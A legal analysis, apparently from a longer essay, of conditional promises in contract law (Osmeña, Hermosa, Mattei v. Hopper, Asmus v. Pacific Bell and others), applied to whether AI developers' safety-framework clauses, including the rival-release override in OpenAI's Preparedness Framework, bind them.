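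Two Philippine decisions show how hard the classes are to apply. Both concern a debtor who would pay when a house or other property was sold, and both came under article 1115 of the old code, which had the same rule as article 1182. In *Tomas Osmeña vs. Cenona Rama* (1909), Rama had borrowed money in 1890 and 1891, to be repaid in sugar. In 1902 she signed a note promising to pay her debt if the house she lived in was sold. When her creditor sued in 1906, she argued that the time limit for bringing claims had passed. The Supreme Court of the Philippines said that if her words about the house were a condition, the condition depended on her will alone and was void. But she still had to pay, because the court treated the note as an unconditional acknowledgment of the debt, which kept the claim from lapsing.

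Fernando Hermosa borrowed from Epifanio Longara for himself and his family between 1932 and 1944, promising to repay as soon as he received money from the sale of his property in Spain. He died in 1944, and his estate sold the property three years later. In *Luz Hermosa v. Epifanio M. Longara* (1953), the estate cited *Osmeña* and argued before the Supreme Court of the Philippines that the condition was void. Justice Labrador dismissed the statement in *Osmeña* as an assumption unnecessary to that ruling. He classed Hermosa's condition as mixed, because a sale required a buyer who was ready and able to meet Hermosa's terms. A promise to pay "if he decides to sell his house" would have been potestative, but Hermosa had already decided to sell, or had let his creditors believe he had. If he had deliberately blocked the sale, the law would have treated it as having happened. The estate owed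 about 15,000 pesos.

Chief Justice Paras dissented on this point and called the distinction "a mere play of words". Nobody could have forced Hermosa to sell, because he had never agreed to a price or any other binding terms. Paras has a point, since selling Rama's house required a buyer just as much as selling Hermosa's property did. The opposite treatment was also convenient, because it made the debtor's side pay in both cases. Striking out the condition saved the creditor's claim in *Osmeña*, but in *Hermosa* it would have made the debt due so early that the claim was out of time.

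Labrador's better argument is that a debtor who has led his creditor to expect a sale may not block it. He would promise very little if he remained free to refuse every offer, but this limit gives the condition some content even though much of it is under his control. An American court could apply much the same reasoning to a buyer's mortgage condition.

French law puts a heavier burden on the promisor here. According to the summary of *Lefebvre v. Segard* (2002) in the University of Texas School of Law's *Commercial Law*, France's highest civil court held that a promisor whose obligation depends on a condition must actively and genuinely do all he can to bring it about, and must prove that he did. The Restatement requires the promisor to prove that his conduct made no difference, but only once there has been a breach.

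### A developer that causes its own trigger

A developer's actions can influence whether a rival releases a dangerous AI model, even though the release seems to be a casual condition because it depends on a third party. Suppose a developer promises to stop its models from giving detailed help with biological weapons until a rival releases a model that gives such help freely. The developer had planned to release its next model in September but releases it in June, with the safeguard in place. The rival, afraid of losing customers, rushes out its own model without a comparable safeguard. The developer then announces that it is free to drop its own.

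The developer's original promise was not illusory. A promise can bind even if its condition is partly within the promisor's control, as *Scott* shows, and the developer could not have forced the rival to release anything. The remaining question is whether the developer may rely on a release that it helped to provoke.

I assume for now that the developer made the promise in a contract, since the duty of good faith in section 205 is a duty between contracting parties. Either the absence of a dangerous rival release is a condition of the duty to keep the safeguard, in which case section 245 applies, or the release is an event that ends the duty, in which case section 230 applies. Under the Restatement, the first description is preferred when the wording is doubtful. Both sections help the promisee only if the developer breached, but they require different degrees of causation. Under section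 245 the breach need only have contributed materially to the rival's release, while under section 230 the release must be the result of the breach.

An early release is probably not a breach by itself. The developer never promised to wait until September, and it kept the safeguard on the model it released. Its customers knew that it had competitors and could expect it to compete. A promisee might reply that courts tend to read unclear terms against the party that drafted them, and that a trigger meant to protect the developer from its rivals' recklessness should not cover recklessness the developer set off. That is a fair argument about the purpose of the clause, but to accept it, a court would have to find an unwritten restriction on the timing of releases.

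The closest decided case favors the promisor. In *M. D. Taylor v. Uy Tieng Piao* (Supreme Court of the Philippines, 1922), a firm hired Taylor to work at a planned oil factory. It could cancel his contract if the machinery failed, for any reason, to arrive in Manila within six months. The oil business became less promising, and the firm either cancelled its order for the machinery or could not pay for it. It then dismissed Taylor, and the court allowed it to rely on the clause even though the firm might have caused the failure itself. The obvious explanation is that the words "for any reason" gave Taylor notice that he was taking this risk. A court might treat a trigger the same way if it refers only to what a rival has released, whatever led to the release.

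Two changes to the facts would greatly strengthen the promisee's case. If the developer could release in June only by skipping safety tests it had also promised to carry out, the release would itself breach an express term. And if its internal messages showed that it released early hoping to provoke the rival and get rid of the safeguard, a court could find a breach of good faith, much as it would with the owner who persuades the architect to withhold a certificate. Without the messages, the release would look exactly like ordinary competition.

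Once the promisee had proved a breach and a material contribution, the developer would bear the burden under section 245 of showing that the rival would have released an unprotected model anyway. That would take evidence of the rival's plans, which a competitor is unlikely to volunteer. If the developer failed, it would have to keep the safeguard as though the rival had released nothing.

The French rule could also apply to the original facts. Under the text in French Business Law's *Article 1304-3 of the French Civil Code*, a resolutory condition counts as not having occurred if the party with an interest in it caused it. The article does not mention a breach, so the argument would be about whether the developer *caused* the release, given that the rival made its own decision and could have kept its protections. To settle this in advance, a developer could write into its framework that a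 rival's release does not count if it follows the developer's own early release.

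## Mattei v. Hopper: an outside event that the promisor judges

Peter Mattei was planning a shopping centre and wanted the plot next door, which belonged to Amelia Hopper. She rejected several of his offers as too low, then made one herself, which he accepted the same day. He put down $1,000 of the $57,500 price and had 120 days to complete the purchase. The agreement's final paragraph made the deal "subject to Coldwell Banker & Company obtaining leases satisfactory to the purchaser", because Mattei did not want to commit to the land until he had arranged suitable tenants.

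Before the 120 days ran out, Hopper announced through her lawyer that she would not sell. She later learned that Mattei had satisfactory leases and was offering the rest of the price, but she did not deliver the deed. When he sued, she argued that the agreement was illusory because he had to buy only if the leases satisfied him, which left him free not to buy. The trial court agreed with her, but the California Supreme Court reversed.

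In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), Justice Spence held that Mattei was not free to withdraw "at his own unrestricted pleasure", because he had to judge the leases in good faith. Spence quoted the first Restatement to show that a promisor's claim to be dissatisfied is not conclusive. The dissatisfaction must be genuine, and not merely with the contract. Mattei could not have used the leases as an excuse to withdraw if he had found a cheaper plot.

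Two earlier California decisions had suggested that clauses of this kind were illusory. One concerned a buyer's approval of the apartments in a building, and the other concerned approval of the easements on a piece of land. In both, the judges had looked for an objective standard and found none. Spence disapproved of this reasoning because a court that cannot ask what would satisfy a reasonable person can still ask whether the buyer was honest.

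### Omni Group: a report from the buyer's own experts

Omni Group, a property company, agreed to buy land from a couple named Clark at $2,000 an acre. The purchase depended on a feasibility report by an engineer and an architect of Omni's choice. If the report satisfied Omni, Omni had to notify the Clarks within 15 days, and without notice the deal was void. Omni therefore had more control than Mattei, since it would choose the experts as well as judge their work.

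The Clarks backed out and, like Hopper, argued that the buyer had promised nothing. Judge James (1982), in *Omni Group, Inc. v. Seattle-First National Bank*, found two duties in the clause. Omni had to make a good-faith attempt to get the kind of report developers normally use, much as a buyer who needs a mortgage must try to get one. It then had to assess the report and, if it was satisfactory, give notice and buy. James did not decide whether the test was Omni's actual satisfaction or a reasonable person's, since neither would make the promise illusory.

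Omni had decided to go ahead without a report. But James noted that a party cannot create a contract by waiving the condition that makes its promise illusory, so Omni's promise had to be real from the beginning. James held that it was, and the court ordered the sale to go through.

In both cases the buyer wanted the land and the seller wanted to get out of the contract, so nobody accused Mattei or Omni of judging dishonestly. The courts could therefore announce a duty to judge honestly without having to decide whether a buyer had broken it. Cases in which the promisor did refuse to be satisfied are a better guide to what the duty requires.

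### Section 228: a reasonable person or an honest one

General Motors rejected the aluminium walls of an addition to a Chevrolet factory in Indiana because the finish did not look uniform when viewed in bright sunlight from a sharp angle. The contractor then refused to pay the remaining $23,000 to Morin, which had put up the walls. The contract made the owner's decision on "artistic effect" final.

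In *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc*, Posner (1983) relied on section 228 of the Restatement (Second), which applies when a promisor's duty depends on being satisfied with what the promisee has done. If it is practicable to decide whether a reasonable person in the promisor's position would be satisfied, a court should prefer to read the clause as requiring the promisor to perform when such a person would be satisfied, even if the promisor is not.

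Posner contrasts a steel plant that rejects pig iron for its looks with a buyer who rejects a portrait of himself. Nobody would expect the iron supplier to have accepted that risk, so the plant must act reasonably. The portrait buyer wants a picture that pleases him "rather than a jury, even a jury of connoisseurs", so he need only be honest. The factory wall was more like the pig iron, because the words about artistic effect came from a standard form and unpainted aluminium is rarely uniform. Morin won, though Posner said that even an unreasonable rejection would have been proper if the parties had clearly meant to leave the matter to General Motors' taste.

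Courts generally apply the reasonable-person test to quality, fitness and mechanical performance, and the honest-judgment test to taste and personal judgment. Spence put Mattei's leases in the second group even though they were commercial, because a buyer would have to weigh their length, rents and restrictions, and each tenant's finances and character. *Instruction 5.03* (2024), one of Massachusetts's instructions for civil juries, quotes a 1935 case that also starts from subject matter. But it applies the reasonable-person test to a separate class of contracts, those that do not call for the promisor's personal satisfaction.

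The line between the groups is not sharp. David Hutton paid $25,000 for a franchise to sell monogrammed clothing and was entitled to a refund if he could not get "financing suitable to him" within 90 days. Writing for the majority of an Ohio appeals court in *Hutton v. Monograms Plus, Inc.*, Wolff (1992) applied the reasonable-person test because the subject was financial and nothing showed that the test would be impracticable. A third judge thought that loans have as many variables as leases and would have asked only whether Hutton was honest.

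The wording of a satisfaction clause can override its subject matter. Wolff describes an older case in which the Dr. Pepper company could cancel a bottler's licence if it was not satisfied with sales, and its good-faith judgment was "sole, exclusive and final". Sales growth is easy to measure, yet the court asked only whether the company had judged in good faith.

### What a self-judged trigger requires

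The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that may lower a safeguard if it concludes that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protection. Section 228 does not strictly apply, because the rival is not performing anything for the promisee. But Mattei's tenants were not performing anything for the promisee either, and Spence held that the duty of good faith still applied.

Different legal tests might apply to different parts of such a trigger. Other experts can run their own evaluations to check whether the rival's model can help someone build a biological weapon, so a reasonableness test seems practicable there. Whether the rival's protections are "comparable" could be more like the question about the leases, because the developer may have to weigh how often the protections fail, who can switch them off and what the rival does about misuse. Any standard of confirmation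 that OpenAI or Anthropic has written into its own framework would carry more weight than these default tests.

Even the honest-judgment test requires more than sincerity. Under the Restatement illustrations that Open Casebook reprints, an owner must pay a builder once the owner's architect is satisfied. If the architect is honestly dissatisfied, the builder gets nothing, even if other experts disagree. But if the architect never inspected the work properly, or made a gross mistake about the facts, the builder can recover as long as the architect ought reasonably to have been satisfied, because the parties had assumed that the architect would exercise real judgment. These illustrations are only an analogy, since they concern a third party and are meant to protect builders who have already done the work, but a developer that benefits from its own finding hardly deserves more trust than an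 architect.

A promisor who is entitled to judge something also breaches the contract by refusing to consider it. LexPlug's *Locke v. Warner Bros., Inc* summarises a 1997 California decision about a development deal between the studio and the director Sondra Locke. Warner could reject any of her proposals, but it breached its duty of good faith if it categorically refused to consider them on their merits, even if it paid her everything the contract required.

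A developer that judges for itself whether the trigger has occurred therefore commits to examining the evidence and believing the finding it reports. Under the reasonable-person test, the evidence must also support that finding.

### If good faith limits every discretion, why have a trigger?

One could object that good faith saved Mattei's promise and the tenants had little to do with it. Every contract carries a duty of good faith, so that duty should also limit a developer that may lower its safeguards at any time and for any reason. Eisenberg (2018), in *Foundational Principles of Contract Law*, says the duty requires a party to believe honestly that its conduct is proper, and that the belief must be at least rational, though it need not be reasonable. If the duty applies to an unconditioned override, the override is not empty, and an external trigger adds nothing essential.

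Older case law gives the objection some support. In *Hawkins v. Graham* (1889), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court remarked that it would be difficult to call an agreement a contract if the customer's mere declaration of dissatisfaction were conclusive. Such agreements usually required the declaration to be honest. A court could presumably rescue an unconditioned override by requiring honesty too.

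In the California case *Third Story Music, Inc. v. Waits*, Epstein (1995) considered a contract that let the buyer of rights to Tom Waits's music choose whether to market it. He held that good faith did not limit that choice, because the buyer had already paid substantial consideration. But The Recorder (2011), a legal newspaper, quotes an exception from the decision. Courts may imply a limit on an express discretion in the "relatively rare instances" when a literal reading would make the agreement illusory, contrary to the parties' clear intention. An unconditioned override seems an obvious candidate for such a limit.

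A developer that reserves the right to withdraw at any time and for any reason has shown rather clearly that it does not intend to be bound. In the California Supreme Court's *Steiner v. Thexton* (2010), Martin Steiner had agreed to buy ten acres for $500,000 once he had obtained county approval to divide the seller's land, but he could drop the purchase at his "absolute and sole discretion". When the seller pulled out, Steiner argued that good faith limited this discretion, so he too had been bound. The court disagreed. Steiner could have withdrawn even if every approval had come through, and he testified that he could have left for a better deal. The court distinguished ordinary contracts with a loan or inspection contingency, where a party may withdraw only if the contingency fails.

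Dr. Pepper's "sole" judgment differed from Steiner's "sole" discretion because Steiner's clause gave him no question to answer. Dr. Pepper had to judge whether the bottler had done what the licence required, and it could answer that question dishonestly.

Steiner won his appeal on another ground. His promise to seek the approvals may have been illusory at first, but he and his partner had since done most of the work. That bound the seller to keep the offer open but did not bind Steiner to buy. By the same logic, an AI developer that had kept its safeguards for years under an override with no conditions would still be free to drop them.

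*Steiner* is the law of one state, and another court might be more willing to read in a duty of good faith. Even then, a promisee challenging an unconditioned override could attack only the developer's motive, because the override does not depend on any fact. If the override required a triggering event, the promisee could instead show that the event did not happen, or that the developer had no evidence that it had.

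This contrast is weaker when the developer judges the trigger and need only be honest, because the promisee must then also prove something about the developer's state of mind. But a belief about a rival's model is easier to test than a motive, because it should rest on test results or other records and a court can compare it with the facts. Wolff added that even under the honest-judgment test, Hutton could not have won without a trial unless he produced evidence that his dissatisfaction was genuine.

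Another, simpler problem with relying on good faith is that a published safety framework may not be a contract, in which case section 205 does not apply. A trigger is part of the framework's text either way.

### The same facts under both clauses

Suppose a university pays for access to an AI model, and the developer promises to keep a filter that blocks detailed help with biological weapons. One version of the contract lets the developer remove the filter if it concludes that a rival has released an equally capable model without a comparable filter. The other version lets the developer remove the filter at any time for any reason.

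A rival releases a new model in March, and a trade website reports that the model has no such filter. The developer's sales staff have complained for months that their own filter blocks harmless questions and drives customers away. In April the developer removes the filter without testing the rival's model. An afternoon of testing would have shown that the rival's model had a comparable filter. The university sues.

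Under the first contract, the university would show that the rival's filter worked and that the developer never checked. That should be enough under the reasonable-person test. Under the honest-judgment test, the developer could reply that it sincerely believed the website, but its position would be much like that of the architect who did not inspect the building. The university would not have to explain why the developer removed the filter.

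Under the second contract, the same evidence is almost useless because the right to remove the filter never depended on the rival. The university's best documents are now the sales staff's complaints, which show only that the developer wanted to keep its customers. That is an ordinary business reason, no worse than Steiner's better deal. The university would need evidence of something like spite, and even that might not help under *Steiner*.

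The first contract also has limits. Suppose the developer had tested the rival's model for two weeks, found that its filter missed a third of dangerous requests, and honestly concluded that it was not comparable, although most outside experts thought it was. The university might still win under the reasonable-person test, but it would lose under the honest-judgment test, and the developer could remove its own filter.

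## Asmus v. Pacific Bell: a published policy withdrawn before its condition occurred

Mattei could get out of his purchase only through the clause about leases. Pacific Bell, a California telephone company, also made a promise to its managers with only one stated way out, but the California Supreme Court allowed it to end the promise in a way the text did not mention.

In 1986 Pacific Bell announced an employment security policy for managers. It would retrain or reassign managers whose jobs it abolished, provided they still met its expectations. It would maintain the policy so long as there was "no change that will materially affect Pacific Bell's business plan achievement". In questions and answers issued with the policy, the company explained that major changes in the economy or in public policy could threaten the business's viability, and assured managers that the phrase was not meant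 as an "easy out".

The chief executive warned managers in January 1990 that the policy might not last. In October 1991 the company announced that it would end the policy on April 1, 1992, because it needed more flexibility to compete. A new scheme offered severance pay to managers who resigned and better pensions to those who stayed.

Sixty former managers sued in federal court. The fifty-two who had signed releases giving up such claims lost. The other eight won at first, when the district court held that an employer that has stated how long a policy will last, or when it may end, must keep to those terms unless its employees have agreed to a change more clearly than by staying in their jobs. Pacific Bell agreed to offer no evidence that its business had changed enough to meet the condition, and accepted judgment against it on liability so that it could appeal on the law.

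The federal appeals court then asked the California Supreme Court a question of state law, as it may when no state decision settles the matter. The question was whether an employer may withdraw a policy of this kind, once it has become part of the employment contract, "even though the specified condition has not occurred". Chin, writing for four of the seven judges, answered yes on June 1, 2000.

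### A condition too vague to set a duration

Chin treated the policy as a unilateral contract, in which only one party makes a promise and the other accepts by doing something. Both sides agreed that the managers had accepted by continuing to work, but disagreed about how the contract could end.

Most states that had considered the matter let an employer end such a policy if it had kept the policy for a reasonable time, gave reasonable notice, and did not interfere with vested benefits (those employees had already earned, such as a pension). In *Bankey v. Storer Broadcasting Co.*, a 1989 Michigan case, the court had let an employer replace its policy of dismissing people only for cause, although the employer had never reserved a right to change it.

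That rule covers contracts of indefinite duration. The managers replied that their contract had a definite duration because it would last until the stated change occurred. Chin held that a future event fixes a contract's duration only if it is "an ascertainable event which necessarily implies termination", and he thought nobody could reasonably measure this change. Pacific Bell had described the change as the result of forces beyond its control, and it had nothing to do with what the company and its managers owed each other. The condition therefore did not restrict the company's power to end the policy.

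The court also held that six years was a reasonable time for the policy to have been in force, and that about six months was more than reasonable notice. Job security was not a vested benefit. The company did not have to give separate consideration for the change, because the managers had accepted the new terms as they had accepted the old ones, by continuing to work.

Chin's remark about outside forces is awkward because, in the cases on illusory promises, the promisor's lack of control over an event helps to make the promise real. Here that lack of control helped persuade the court that the event could not bind Pacific Bell to anything. The two ideas can be reconciled, since an event can be both beyond the promisor's control and hard to identify. People can argue for years, for example, about whether a market has changed "materially". But Pacific Bell had to measure only the effect on its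 own earnings, not the economy itself.

### The managers' argument that the promise was illusory

The managers also argued that their contract would be illusory if Pacific Bell could end it at will. They wanted to enforce the company's promise, so they argued that the court should avoid this result by denying that the company had such a power.

Chin accepted the usual rule that an unqualified right to cancel makes a promise illusory, but held that the law limited Pacific Bell's right by requiring fairness and reasonable notice. The company had to follow the policy until it ended, so even a temporary promise of job security could be worth having.

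If Pacific Bell had abolished a manager's job in December 1991 and refused to find her another, she would have had a good claim unless the company proved that the stated change had occurred. A manager who lost his job in 1994 had no claim under the policy, whether or not the change had occurred. Chin's answer therefore saves the promise from being illusory, but once the policy had run for a reasonable time, the managers could count on little more than protection during the notice period.

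### The dissent: a stated condition should hold

Chief Justice George, joined by two colleagues, thought the majority had answered a different question from the one the federal court asked, which was about a condition that had not occurred. Pacific Bell conceded that the change had not happened, which nobody could know if there were no way to ascertain whether it had. In the federal appeals court, the company had called the condition "a specific economic standard" for layoffs. George added that a large company knows how to measure its rate of return and its earnings, and has to report such things to its shareholders.

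He also cited older California decisions that enforced contracts with open-ended conditions. One distributorship was to last as long as the maker's goods "find ready sale" on the West Coast. Another contract gave someone the right to occupy a house until a set period after a war ended. No one could have predicted when the war would end or when the goods would stop selling, if they ever did.

Pacific Bell also argued that the condition described only one of the circumstances in which it could end the policy. George answered that the company had told managers it would keep the policy if no such change occurred, not that it might. A manager who read that the condition was no "easy out" would hardly have guessed that the company could end the policy without meeting it. If the wording was uncertain, the court should have read it against Pacific Bell, which wrote it.

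George was especially troubled that an employer could offer job security when managers were scarce, then withdraw it in the kind of downturn they had wanted it for. He would have let Pacific Bell adopt a different policy for new employees, but required it to offer existing employees something beyond continued employment in return for giving up the old policy. He quoted the Arizona Supreme Court, which thought it absurd that "the employer's threat to breach its promise of job security provides consideration" for cancelling the promise.

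George seems right about whether the condition was ascertainable, because the company's concession is hard to dismiss. The company had also conceded that it could not unilaterally cancel a policy of definite duration, so the result depended on whether the condition was ascertainable, which the majority discussed only briefly. The majority's better argument is the practical one that the stated change might never occur, and Pacific Bell would then owe its 1986 managers job security for the rest of their careers, however much its business needed to adapt. But Pacific Bell had chosen those terms and could have included an end date.

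### A promise with more than one exit

A promisor is bound only while *every* exit is closed. A court therefore cannot judge a promise by its narrowest exit.

If an AI developer may lower a safeguard once a rival releases a dangerous model, how much that trigger restricts the developer depends on what else the document allows:

| Power to amend | How long the developer is bound if no rival acts | What the trigger does |
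|---|---|---|
| None | Indefinitely | Provides the only way out |
| On 90 days' notice | Until 90 days after it gives notice | Provides a faster way out |
| At once, by publishing a new version | Until it publishes the new version | Saves the developer from having to publish first |

The trigger limits the developer in the first row, but in the other two it mainly lets the developer lower the safeguard sooner or with less trouble than an amendment would. A reader who sees only the trigger could easily mistake the second or third arrangement for the first.

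Even in the third row, the developer could commit one breach, by lowering the safeguard while the old text is still on its website. Chin insisted that Pacific Bell could not ignore its policy while the policy was in force, and the same reasoning would require a developer to amend the text before lowering the safeguard. The promise might still fail as a contract for lack of notice, as United Healthcare's promise to arbitrate did in *Cheek*. But a duty to change the text openly first could matter where some other law requires a company to follow its published policy.

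Pacific Bell's policy had no amendment clause, but the court allowed the company to withdraw it because it found the condition too vague to set a duration. By the same reasoning, a developer that writes a vague condition could gain a right to withdraw its whole commitment on reasonable notice, which would reward unclear drafting. OpenAI and Anthropic need this right less because each reserves the power to revise its framework.

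### Does the specific term limit the general one?

A promisee could reply that if a developer has specified when it may lower a safeguard, a court should not let it use a general power of amendment to lower it in other circumstances. California's ordinary rules of interpretation support this argument. Courts there read a contract as a whole, try to give effect to every part, and apply a particular provision over a general one when the two are inconsistent.

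The California Court of Appeal's *McCaskey v. CSAA* (2010) shows the effect these rules can have. An automobile association had promised to lower its insurance agents' sales quotas by 15 percent at age 55 with 15 years' service, and by a further 25 percent at 60 with 20 years. It dropped the reductions in 2001, soon after three long-serving agents had qualified. They refused to sign the new plan, and by 2005 all three had lost their jobs. The association relied on *Asmus*, on its power to dismiss agents without cause, and on its reserved right to modify the compensation plan.

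The court read both powers as subject to the promise of lower quotas. Otherwise the association could have dismissed agents for missing the full quota the day after they earned a lower one, and the promise would have been illusory. The court sent the contract claim back for trial.

It also limited *Asmus* to contracts that give a court no basis for determining how long the parties meant a promise to last. The lower quotas were evidently meant to ease agents into retirement, which suggested that the quotas should last at least until age 65. The policy's 28-year existence did not help the association, because the policy had not yet imposed any real burden with respect to these three agents.

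But the court left most of the amendment power intact. The association could still revise the plan as a whole and drop the reductions for agents who had not yet qualified. *McCaskey* therefore protects people who have already earned something under a specific promise. Few beneficiaries of a safety commitment have done so, though a customer who prepaid for two years because of a particular safeguard might be in a similar position.

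In *Harris v. TAP Worldwide, LLC* (2016), the California Court of Appeal considered two amendment clauses, both drafted by the employer. The employee handbook allowed the employer to change any policy at any time, "with or without prior notice". An appendix required both sides to arbitrate disputes, and the employer could change that agreement only to keep up with changes in the law, for future disputes, and on 30 days' written notice. Dwayne Harris, a warehouse worker, sued for discrimination and argued that the broad clause made the promise to arbitrate illusory. The court applied the narrower clause, because a specific term prevails over a general one, and ordered him to arbitrate.

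Harris's employer had expressly limited its power to *amend* the arbitration agreement, so the two clauses plainly conflicted. But a trigger for lowering a safeguard need not conflict with a power to revise the document. The developer can argue that the trigger governs only what it may do under the current text, and that the amendment clause lets it change that text. Pacific Bell made a similar argument, that its condition described only one way for the policy to end.

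The strength of that argument depends on the notice period. If amendments require 90 days' notice, the trigger has a separate use because it lets the developer respond to a rival at once, and a court can give effect to both clauses without narrowing either. If the developer can amend immediately, the trigger is almost redundant, and the rule that every part of a contract should have some effect favors the promisee. A court therefore has the most reason to read an amendment power narrowly when the power is broadest and does the most damage to the promise.

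Pacific Bell promised to *maintain* the policy itself until the change occurred. That wording gave George a strong textual argument, but the majority still rejected it. A clause that only permits a developer to lower one safeguard after a rival's release gives less textual support for limiting the developer's ability to rewrite the framework. A developer that wanted to give up that option could state that it will also not amend the safeguard before such a release.

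The argument from the specific term would probably stop a developer from using an amendment to excuse something it had already done or to take away protection someone had earned. It is much less likely to stop an open amendment that applies only to the future.

### How later courts have used the case

The managers asked the California Supreme Court to reconsider, but it refused in August 2000, though the three dissenters wanted to. The next year, the federal appeals court applied Chin's answer in a short unpublished ruling. It reversed the judgment for the eight managers and ordered judgment for Pacific Bell.

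Since *Asmus*, California employers have cited the case mainly to defend arbitration agreements that they can change, arguing that a power to amend does not make a promise illusory if the law limits its use. In a case about the used-car retailer CarMax, the California Court of Appeal (2014) went further than Chin had needed to in *Asmus*. It remarked that even a clause allowing changes without advance notice is not illusory, because the duty of good faith limits it. In *Harris*, the court gave this as a second reason for its decision and abandoned a contrary ruling from its own division.

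A promisee might also challenge an amendment as a breach of good faith. If a developer amends its framework only to avoid a trigger that has not occurred, a court could find that it misused its power to amend. *Asmus* does not settle this, since the managers did not allege that Pacific Bell had acted in bad faith. But the majority did not object to the company's stated reason, that it wanted to compete more successfully, and a developer would very likely give the same reason.

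Other states are divided. George cited decisions from Arizona, Connecticut, Illinois and Wyoming that require employees to agree before an employer can withdraw a binding policy. Bales and DeMichele report that most courts refuse to enforce employment arbitration agreements that one side may freely change, for reasons that include the promise being illusory. Arnow-Richman's *Modifying At-Will Employment Contracts* proposes that courts everywhere enforce a change to an existing employee's terms only if the employee had reasonable advance notice. This rule would apply Chin's notice requirement in every state, but it would give a stated condition no more force than he did.

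### Promises to employees and promises to the public

Pacific Bell's policy was binding because of what its managers did in return. Chin quoted an earlier California decision on why employers make such promises: employees are happier, stop looking for other jobs and are less likely to leave. Garrison (2016) describes a similar rule in the Restatement of Employment Law, under which an employer's policy statements may bind it because it benefits from them. Whether a particular statement is binding is often a question of fact. A prominent disclaimer may show that the employer did not intend to be bound, but it does not always succeed.

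Members of the public who read a developer's safety framework have usually done nothing comparable to the managers' continued work for Pacific Bell, and even the developer's own engineers might struggle to show that they have a contract. Some engineers may have taken their jobs because of the framework, but it promises safeguards on AI models rather than a personal benefit like the job security Pacific Bell promised its managers.

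The difference also weakens the case for letting the promisor withdraw. Pacific Bell could write to each manager, who then had about six months to look for another job. A developer can announce an amendment on its website, but people who might suffer from a biological attack cannot use the notice period to move out of danger. Chin inferred that the managers accepted the new terms because they kept working, but a court cannot infer the same of potential victims, who have no job or other relationship with the developer that they could leave.

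## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model. The second version, dated April 15, 2025, covers three areas of AI capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines two levels in each area. A model with High capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help.

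Before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability, the model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability must also have them during development. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

Section 4.3 is the override clause. It applies if another leading developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only within three limits:

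- OpenAI must assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

### What would violate section 4.3

Each part of the clause rules something out:

| Requirement | Conduct that would violate it | Evidence that would show it |
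|---|---|---|
| A rival has a High or Critical system | OpenAI lowers a safeguard because a weaker rival model is winning customers | OpenAI's own capability tests, run on the rival's model |
| The rival lacks comparable safeguards | OpenAI relies on a rival whose protections are about as good as its own | Attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from both models |
| OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this | OpenAI relies on a press report or a rumor | Internal records that contain no test of the rival's model |
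| The change stays in the same area | OpenAI relaxes biological safeguards after a rival's cybersecurity release | A comparison of OpenAI's safeguards in each area before and after |
| No meaningful increase in overall risk | OpenAI makes no assessment, or ignores the one it made | The assessment, its date and any objections from staff |
| Public acknowledgement | OpenAI lowers the safeguard and tells no one | A change in the model's behavior with no matching announcement |
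| More protective than the rival, with supporting information | OpenAI drops to the rival's level, or publishes nothing to back its claim | Side-by-side tests of the two models |

The trigger is hard for OpenAI to confirm. When OpenAI tests its own models for dangerous abilities, it uses a version that rarely refuses, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. It has no such version of a rival's model. If the rival's public model gives working instructions for a weapon, that shows both the capability and the missing safeguard. If the model refuses, OpenAI learns that a safeguard exists but not how capable the model would be without it. The clause also covers systems that a rival has *developed* but not released, so OpenAI might want to rely on a model it cannot test at all.

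A promisor that judges whether its own condition has been met must judge honestly, as the buyer did in *Mattei*. The word "rigorously" holds OpenAI to a higher standard, which a sincere belief based on a website's report would not meet. There should also be records of the judgment, since OpenAI undertakes to document the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning. This internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews test results and recommends whether to deploy a model.

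The limit on overall risk is the weakest because it only requires OpenAI to assess the risk itself. It also gets easier to meet the more reckless the rival is. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from the rival's model, OpenAI can argue that its own model would add little risk.

The duty to stay more protective than the rival somewhat weakens that argument. Suppose that in a standard test OpenAI's filter stops 95 of every 100 dangerous requests and the rival's stops 60. OpenAI could lower its filter to 65 but not to 60. That minimum may be disappointing, but it is definite, like Williston's promise to give one of a thousand listed things. It nearly disappears if the rival has no filter, since almost any safeguard is better than none. If several rivals are careless, OpenAI could presumably compare itself with the worst. It may also be unclear which company is more protective if their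 safeguards differ in kind, for example if the rival checks users' identities and OpenAI filters requests.

This limit would also slow a race between two developers that had both adopted the clause. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards from 95 to 65, the rival at 60 could not lower its own in response, because OpenAI's would still be better. The race would continue only if one of them was not bound by such a rule.

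Public acknowledgement is the easiest requirement to enforce, because a regulator would need to show only that OpenAI lowered a safeguard under the clause and did not announce it.

### The announcement, the critics and OpenAI's reasons

Most people probably learned about the clause from a looser summary published the same day. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It then mentions confirmation, public acknowledgement, the assessment of overall risk and more protective safeguards.

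The announcement's summary refers to a "high-risk system" instead of the two defined capability levels, and to OpenAI's "requirements" generally instead of its safeguards in one area. It leaves out the duty to share supporting information. It also says OpenAI will confirm that "the risk landscape has actually changed", which is vaguer than confirming what a particular rival did. But the summary is stricter than the framework in one respect, because it mentions only systems that a rival *releases*. A promisee could argue that OpenAI told the public it would wait for a release. That argument is not strong, because the framework is the operative document and clearly says "develop or release".

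Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the criticism for Fortune the next day in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the sentence in the announcement pointed to a race to the bottom. He said it signaled that nothing the company says about safety is "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governs its decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, said the race was already speeding up.

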